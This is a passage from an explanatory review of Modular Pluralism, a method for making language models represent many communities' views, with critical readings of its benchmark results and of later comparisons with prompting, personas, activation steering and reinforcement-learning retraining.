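| Llama 3 8B | 0.012 → 0.024 | 0.393 → 0.329 | 0.201 → 0.170 |
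| Gemma 7B | 0.008 → 0.006 | 0.459 → 0.354 | 0.232 → 0.172 |

Llama 3 and Gemma became less certain about the dilemmas but stayed almost fully certain about the easy cases. This fits the researchers' explanation that the comments agree when the answer is clear and conflict when it isn't. But it is weaker evidence than it looks, because a model that is already certain of an easy answer may be unaffected by the comments.

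The Llama 2 7B result is stronger evidence. On the easy cases, the model began further from the target than a coin toss would be, so it must often have given the wrong action a high probability. Flattening its probabilities could have brought it only about as close as a coin toss, which is at a distance of 0.46 if the paper uses natural logarithms, as it appears to (they make every distance 17% smaller than base-2 logarithms do). It reached 0.209, so reading the comments must have moved it toward the right actions.

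Across its two central models, *Modular Pluralism* reports an overall distance 16.1% below the strongest baseline's. On the same scale, however, a model that gave both actions a probability of 0.5 in every scenario would score about 0.23 overall. The method reached 0.153 with aligned ChatGPT, but aligned Llama 2 13B and 70B scored 0.238 and 0.250, slightly worse than the coin toss. With unaligned Gemma the method increased the distance, from 0.167 to 0.202. (The paper's overall figure for prompting unaligned Gemma, 0.1045, must be a mistake, because it is lower than both of the figures it averages.)

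On GlobalOpinionQA, the method lowered the average distance for aligned ChatGPT to 0.316, from 0.390 with the best baseline. For aligned Llama 2 13B, the distance fell from 0.322 to 0.286. The lowest average distance was 0.274, which the method reached with both unaligned main models. The distance fell by 25.8% for the United States but by only 9.3% for Nigeria, a gap the researchers attribute to the Western slant of the community models' sources. With unaligned Llama 2 13B, the distance for Nigeria rose from 0.274 to 0.296.

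Those two percentages are gains over the plain baseline, which, according to the appendix, did not receive the line naming the country. Compared with the prompting baseline, which included that line, the average reductions are about 19% for the United States and 6% for Nigeria, based on the paper's figures. The measure also ignores the order of the options. If everyone in a country answers "a great deal", a model that puts all its probability on "a fair amount" is scored as equally far away as one that puts it all on "not at all".

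The researchers examined the flattening objection by measuring entropy, H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, which is 0 when a model is certain and grows as it spreads probability over more answers. The method raised the entropy of aligned ChatGPT from 0.40 to 0.71. The entropy of unaligned ChatGPT stayed about the same, at 1.07 before and 1.06 after, but the model still moved closer to the survey answers, which is good evidence that flattening cannot explain its gain.

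The objection still applies to the aligned version, because its answers did become much flatter. The researchers also measured entropy on OpinionQA, not on either distributional task. The paper doesn't include a direct test, which would flatten the plain model's answers to the same entropy, or average its answers after six irrelevant comments, and see how much of the gain remained.

### Does the main model use the comments?

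The researchers again used an inference model to check whether each comment entailed at least one sentence of the final answer. On average, 51.2% did. The rate was higher for comments from the Reddit models (57.7%) than for those from the news models (44.7%), and the researchers suggest this may be because views on social media are more distinctive. They found no significant bias against left, centrist or right-leaning comments. They count the 33.8% of answer sentences that no comment entailed as the main model's own additions.

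The paper's abstract describes main models as "generally faithful" to the comments, which seems generous. The test is lenient, since a comment passes if a single sentence of the answer follows from it, even a bland one. About three of the six comments still fail. A pass also doesn't prove that the comment influenced the answer, because the main model might have written the same sentence without it. A more direct test would have been to swap one community's comment for another's and check whether the answer changed.

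Sentences the main model adds are not necessarily a fault when the goal is to cover many views. In an example about putting an injured animal out of its misery, the community models mostly discussed compassion, veterinary advice and when euthanasia is justified. The main model added that some people believe all living creatures have a right to live. Llama 3 8B and ChatGPT reflected more of the community comments than the other models, and also added more of their own material. But as the main model contributes more of an answer, a smaller share can come from the communities.

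### Larger main models and new communities

The main model's size mattered most when it had to write. As Llama 2 grew from 7 to 13 to 70 billion parameters, value coverage with Modular Pluralism rose from 15.0% to 29.4% to 36.3%, and three-label accuracy on Value Kaleidoscope rose from 48% to 52% to 64%. The researchers conclude that larger models often benefit more. On GlobalOpinionQA, however, the 70B model improved the most (18.6%) mainly because it had the worst score without the method. Its final distance of 0.292 was slightly worse than the 13B model's 0.286. The researchers also tested the 70B model on only a fifth of the data.

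They trained a second, cultural pool on the work of Shi, Li and colleagues (2024), in *CultureBank*, who had gathered about 23,000 descriptions of cultural practices from TikTok and Reddit. The researchers divided these by continent and trained one community model on each part. With ChatGPT, the three pools compared as follows:

| Measure | Political pool | Cultural pool | Mixed pool |
|---|---|---|---|
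| Value coverage (higher is better) | 29.0% | 25.8% | 37.8% |
| Value Kaleidoscope accuracy (higher is better) | 73.0% | 60.5% | 78.3% |
| OpinionQA distance (lower is better) | 0.346 | 0.475 | 0.470 |
| MoralChoice distance (lower is better) | 0.153 | 0.140 | 0.136 |
| GlobalOpinionQA distance (lower is better) | 0.316 | 0.322 | 0.300 |

The pool that mixed political and cultural models did best on everything except OpinionQA. It also supplied more comments than either pool alone, so the gain might come from the number of comments as much as from the cultural perspectives. The cultural models on their own were slightly worse than the political ones, even at matching world opinion.

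The OpinionQA result suggests that the main model often selected comments badly in steerable mode. The mixed pool still contained all six political models, so the main model could have selected only their comments and scored about as well as it did with the political models alone. Instead, it scored hardly better than with the cultural models alone. The paper repeats the experiment for Llama 2 13B, but that column may be mislabelled, because its five scores for the political pool are identical to those listed elsewhere for Llama 2 7B.

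In the last experiment, the researchers added either the Asian or the African model to the six political ones. The Asian model reduced the distance from Japanese and Indian survey answers by an average of 5.2%, and the African model reduced the distance from Nigerian and Kenyan answers by 6.7%. Other countries' scores stayed about the same, so the benefit seems to come from the added culture and not just from a seventh comment. The effect is small, at 0.02 or less on distances of around 0.3.

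## How it compares with prompting, personas, steering and retraining

Feng and colleagues compared Modular Pluralism only with baselines they ran themselves. Since 2025, other researchers have tested it against better prompts, comments from invented characters, changes to a model's internal activity, and retraining a single model. Most of these alternatives covered more views than Modular Pluralism did. It also scored well below its published results when others ran it, and nobody has fully explained why.

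### Prompting

*VITAL* (Shetty, Beheshti and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark of health questions filtered from existing datasets, including three of the four that Feng and colleagues had used. It has 1,649 situations (such as "Abstain from vaccination") for testing coverage, 15,340 items for steering and 1,857 for matching a spread of answers. The filter was loose, as people who checked a tenth of the items judged 80% of those they checked to be about health, and the set includes questions about spanking children.

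The researchers tested eight main models with the original six political community models. They wrote a separate one-sentence prompt for each goal, which made the prompting baseline fairer than the original one. For the aligned versions, value coverage (in percent) and average answer length were:

| Main model | Plain | Prompting | Modular Pluralism | Sentences, prompting | Sentences, Modular Pluralism |
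|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 20.8 | 22.9 | 15.4 | 11.3 | 7.1 |
| Llama 2 13B | 19.4 | 33.0 | 14.8 | 15.3 | 6.7 |
| Llama 2 70B | 20.8 | 23.7 | 18.3 | 11.3 | 9.8 |
| Llama 3 8B | 18.9 | 27.4 | 24.5 | 13.1 | 10.7 |
| Gemma 7B | 38.6 | 40.6 | 22.2 | 17.9 | 9.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 32.4 | 34.4 | 22.3 | 12.6 | 10.0 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 31.3 | 29.4 | 25.1 | 12.7 | 9.6 |
| ChatGPT | 26.7 | 32.2 | 18.1 | 11.6 | 5.2 |

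Prompting beat Modular Pluralism on all eight aligned models, and the plain model beat it on all but Llama 3. Even the mixture-of-experts baseline, which uses a single comment, scored higher on all eight, though sometimes only slightly. Shetty and colleagues write that prompting and the plain model also won on every unaligned model, but their results show Modular Pluralism beating both on unaligned Llama 3 8B and unaligned ChatGPT.

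In the original tests, by contrast, the method had raised aligned ChatGPT's coverage by nearly ten points. Shetty and colleagues conclude that the method is a general solution that struggles in specialised domains such as health. This is plausible because the community models were trained on political news and Reddit. But the health situations come from Value Kaleidoscope, the same collection used in the original coverage test, so the subject alone may not explain such a large reversal.

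The researchers also scored the community models' comments directly to find where values were being lost. Together, the six comments covered 47.8% of the listed values, more than any prompted model's answers did. The aligned models' final answers covered only 15% to 25%, so much of the loss happens when the main model summarises the comments. The comparison exaggerates that loss somewhat, because the metric favours longer text and six comments are longer than one answer. Other values were already missing from the comments. When the question was about donating a kidney "when i have only one", the prompted answer mentioned religious beliefs, but none of the six comments did.

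Modular Pluralism's answers were also shorter than the prompted ones on every model, which counts against them on this metric. Dividing each score by the number of sentences puts Modular Pluralism ahead of prompting on six of the eight models. ChatGPT, for example, covered 3.5% of the values per sentence with Modular Pluralism and 2.8% with prompting. This correction is crude because the first few sentences of any answer probably cover the easiest values. A better test would compare answers of the same length.

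Length may not be the whole explanation, because human judges didn't clearly prefer Modular Pluralism either. In 100 comparisons using ChatGPT, prompting was the strongest baseline against Modular Pluralism in both human and GPT-4 judgments. People judged Modular Pluralism more favorably than GPT-4 did.

The steering results were also poor. On the three-label value task, the method lowered aligned ChatGPT's accuracy from 65.6% to 47.0%, though it had raised accuracy by 13 points in the original tests. It helped only the three Llama 2 models, whose accuracy without it was near or below chance. On opinion questions, all eight aligned models did worse with the method than without it.

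Modular Pluralism did best at matching a spread of answers. It brought all eight aligned models closer to the target on moral scenarios, and seven of the eight on opinion polls. It came closer than prompting on four models for the moral scenarios and six for the polls. However, on each task, the unaligned versions of seven of the eight models were even closer on their own. The method also made the aligned models' answers much flatter (ChatGPT's entropy rose from 0.32 to 1.06), so the earlier objection applies here too, that flattening explains part of the gain.

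### Personas

Instead of training community models, a developer could tell an ordinary model whom to speak for. Shetty and colleagues tried this on a small scale with Mistral 7B, the model underlying the community models. They wrote 60 roles, such as a community health worker and an environmental health activist, and had GPT-4o choose six for each situation. The resulting comments covered 44.2% of the values, 3.6 percentage points less than the 47.8% covered by the trained community models. With ten roles, coverage rose to 49.4%.

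*Pluralistic Alignment for Healthcare*, released in September 2025, develops the idea into a system called EthosAgents. For each question, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 generates six characters, each with a name, a core value, an ethical theory, a right or duty, an emotion and a role in the situation. One example is a "Public Health Steward", a utilitarian who stresses the duty to reduce harm across the population. Qwen2.5 7B then writes a comment of about 180 words for each character, and the main model uses the comments as in Modular Pluralism.

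EthosAgents covered more values than Modular Pluralism on all seven main models tested, by 1 point (Llama 3 8B) to 22 points (Qwen2.5 7B). But the comparison left out the prompting baseline. EthosAgents scored lower than the prompting results in *VITAL* on four of the seven models, including ChatGPT (21.1% against 32.2%).

It is also hard to tell how much the characters contributed. EthosAgents used newer models to invent the characters and write the comments. Its prompt also asked for comments that included moral values and specific rights or duties, and the metric uses reference lists of values, rights and duties. With Qwen2.5 7B as the main model, coverage was 38.0% with one character's comment and 44.3% with six, compared with 22.3% for Modular Pluralism's six comments. Most of the advantage therefore did not come from the number of perspectives.

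Some of the reported numbers are also inconsistent. For three of the six models with a published 95% confidence interval, the headline score falls outside that interval. Coverage for Qwen2.5 14B is 42.7% in the main results but 25.5% in a later table that appears to describe the same setup.

For Modular Pluralism, the most troubling result is a rerun of its original tests. The researchers behind EthosAgents ran both methods with aligned Llama 2 13B:

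| Measure | Modular Pluralism, published | Modular Pluralism, rerun | EthosAgents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value coverage (higher is better) | 29.4% | 22.2% | 30.0% |
| Steerable accuracy (higher is better) | 52.2% and 50.8% | 34.5% | 37.7% |
| Distance from target (lower is better) | 0.238 and 0.286 | 0.56 | 0.38 |

The published column has two figures where the original paper used two tasks. The rerun has one figure per goal and covers only the first 1,000 cases for steering and distance, so those rows are not exact comparisons. The coverage comparison is cleaner because the rerun used the full set of situations, and coverage still fell by seven points.

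The low steering score is consistent with *VITAL*, where the same main model reached 35.1% on health-related value questions. But the distance of 0.56 looks suspect, because Shetty and colleagues found distances of 0.254 and 0.305 for this model, close to the original results. Reading 0.56 as a divergence (the square of the distance), as the table's caption does, would widen the gap, since the distance would then be about 0.75.

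One possible cause is the version of Mistral. Both health papers list version 0.3, while the original paper names two other versions. If the later researchers loaded the released LoRA corrections onto version 0.3, they used them with different weights from the ones they were trained with. Neither paper makes clear whether this happened.

None of these scores measures whether a comment resembles what members of a real community would say, and that resemblance is the main argument for training on their text. *CommunityBench* (Lin and Wei, 2026) offers some evidence that describing a community in a prompt is a weak substitute for such training. Lin and Wei gave 17 models a written profile of a Reddit community, a post and about four replies, and asked which reply the community preferred. The best model, DeepSeek-V3, was right 40.3% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing among four replies.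 Models did worse on small communities. Lin and Wei also trained a 7-billion-parameter model on the communities' preferences, and it predicted individuals' survey answers better than a prompt-based method did. This supports training on community data, although they trained one model on many communities rather than one for each.

### Steering internal activations

Zheng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *VISPA*, replace both the communities and the characters with a pool of 31 values, including tradition, fairness, utilitarianism and karma. A language-inference model picks the six values most relevant to the question. Llama 3 8B then writes one comment for each value while the system alters its activations, the lists of numbers by which each layer of a model represents the text:

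h′ = h + λ · v

Here h is the original activation, v is a direction associated with the value, and λ is the size of the push. To find v, the researchers collected pairs of texts that describe the same scenario with opposite stances on the value. At each layer from 10 to 25, they fitted a simple classifier to tell the two stances apart, and v is the direction in which the classifier's score rises fastest. The system then sets λ to the smallest size at which the classifier gives a high enough probability that the value is present. Only the comment writer needs open weights, so the main model can still be closed.

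The table below shows coverage scores on the health benchmark. The prompting column comes from *VITAL* because Zheng and colleagues also left out that baseline.

| Main model | Prompting | Modular Pluralism | EthosAgents | VISPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 22.9 | 15.4 | 23.1 | 35.9 |
| Llama 2 13B | 33.0 | 14.8 | 22.3 | 35.3 |
| Llama 3 8B | 27.4 | 24.5 | 25.4 | 30.7 |
| Gemma 7B | 40.6 | 22.2 | 30.2 | 43.8 |
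| Qwen2.5 7B | 34.4 | 22.3 | 44.3 | 36.5 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 29.4 | 25.1 | 42.7 | 37.9 |
| ChatGPT | 32.2 | 18.1 | 21.1 | 34.9 |

VISPA easily beat Modular Pluralism on all seven models. It also beat prompting on all of them, but by only two or three points on five, a small gain for a method much more complex than adding one sentence to the prompt.

Two annotators from outside the project compared 100 pairs of answers for each rival method. VISPA won 65 comparisons against Modular Pluralism, tied 1 and lost 34. It lost only 14 to the plain model, 12 to the mixture of experts and 15 to EthosAgents (with 30 ties). Modular Pluralism therefore beat VISPA more often than any other rival did, even though it had the lowest coverage of the four rivals on six of the seven models. As in the original study, readers seem to have valued something in its answers that the coverage score doesn't measure.

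VISPA's choice of values is sometimes odd. Its pool includes "harmfulness", which ranked among the six most relevant values for 66% of the coverage questions, while Ubuntu, a southern African ethic of shared humanity, did so for under 1%. The choice made little difference to coverage: with Llama 2 7B as the main model, six randomly chosen values gave 34.0%, against 35.9% for the selected ones. Pushing the activations in random directions gave only 22.3%, so the directions matter, but almost any set of values seems to produce comments that score well.

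Zheng and colleagues also tried two newer main models. With Gemma 3 12B, Modular Pluralism lowered coverage from 32.4% to 19.7% and accuracy on value questions from 72.5% to 46.2%. But it reduced the distance from poll answers from 0.386 to 0.275, a better result than VISPA's. With Qwen3 8B, it raised coverage slightly, lowered steering accuracy and again moved the model closer to the polls. These results mostly match the pattern from the older models, where Modular Pluralism helped match a population but hurt steering.

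On the original tests with Llama 2 13B, VISPA reached 30.3% coverage, 37.3% steerable accuracy and a distance of 0.25. Zheng and colleagues write that they reran the other methods for this comparison, but their figures for Modular Pluralism and EthosAgents are identical to those from the earlier rerun. Anudeex Shetty and Usman Naseem co-wrote all three papers. The low scores for Modular Pluralism in these papers are therefore closer to one group's finding than to three independent replications.

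### Retraining one model

The comparison most favourable to Modular Pluralism comes from a separate group, Fu, Son and Bogunovic (2026). In *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, they trained a single model to present many perspectives without being asked, using a method they call OP-GRPO.

They started from the Value Kaleidoscope data, removed perspectives that repeated one another, and made sure each situation had at least five. Qwen3 14B wrote 16,000 sample answers, each with a list of perspectives followed by a summary, and the model being trained first learned to imitate these. In the reinforcement-learning stage, it wrote several answers to each question, and training made those that scored above the group's average more likely. The score has three parts:

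R = coverage (up to 1.5) + uniqueness (up to 0.3) + format (up to 0.2)

Suppose a situation has five reference perspectives. An answer that matches three of them, repeats nothing and follows the format scores 1.2 for the matches, 0.3 for uniqueness and 0.2 for format, or 1.7 in total. One that matches only one perspective but meets the other two conditions scores 0.6 + 0.3 + 0.2 = 1.1. A separate similarity model identifies the matches, and each reference can match only one perspective in the answer. When the researchers removed the uniqueness reward, answers kept growing longer. Length creates the same weakness in the value-coverage metric.

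They tested the results on 2,000 situations and on Poole-Dayan and colleagues' benchmark, presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026. The first score is the average probability that a language-inference model assigns to an answer expressing a reference perspective, so it isn't comparable with the value-coverage figures above.

| System | Value Kaleidoscope situations | Poole-Dayan benchmark |
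|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, prompted | 21.2 | 0.394 |
| Qwen3 8B, prompted | 27.3 | 0.337 |
| GPT-OSS 20B, prompted | 34.0 | 0.421 |
| GPT-5.4, prompted | 39.2 | 0.441 |
| Modular Pluralism with Qwen3 14B | 39.2 | 0.389 |
| Qwen3 8B, trained with OP-GRPO | 47.2 | 0.428 |

On the Value Kaleidoscope situations, Modular Pluralism matched GPT-5.4, a far stronger model than its own main model, Qwen3 14B. It did worse than GPT-5.4 on situations with eight or fewer reference perspectives and better on those with nine or more, where six sources of comments might be expected to help most. The comparison doesn't include Qwen3 14B on its own, so it can't show how much the community models added. Qwen3 14B also wrote some of the added reference perspectives, which may have helped it slightly.

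The trained model's lead also deserves less weight, because its training and test situations come from the same source, so it practised producing the kind of perspective that scores well on the test. When Fu and colleagues switched to another inference model, three smaller models trained with OP-GRPO scored 24.0, 25.8 and 27.1 on situations with ten perspectives, and Modular Pluralism scored 26.0. Two of the three therefore scored lower than Modular Pluralism, although the researchers say their method wins in every configuration.

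The study also measured general answer quality, which is rarely done. GPT-5.4 rated answers for helpfulness, clarity, factuality, depth and engagement. Modular Pluralism averaged 4.40, about the same as prompted Qwen3 8B (4.37). It scored below prompted GPT-5.4 (4.58), which was rating its own answers, and the trained Qwen3 8B (4.73).

The Poole-Dayan benchmark is a better test of whether these gains carry over, because its viewpoints come from people. Fu and colleagues used an adjusted version in which Gemini 2.5 Flash, rather than the participants, scored the answers. Modular Pluralism scored below GPT-5.4 and the trained model, and only matched a prompted model with 3 billion parameters. On the Value Kaleidoscope situations, that small model had scored little more than half as high as Modular Pluralism. With 60 questions, gaps of a few hundredths may be noise, but Modular Pluralism's large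 advantage over small prompted models did not appear on this benchmark.

OP-GRPO also addresses only the Overton goal. It does not train the model to answer from a requested perspective or to match a population's distribution of views. A developer would probably have to retrain the model to change its range of perspectives.
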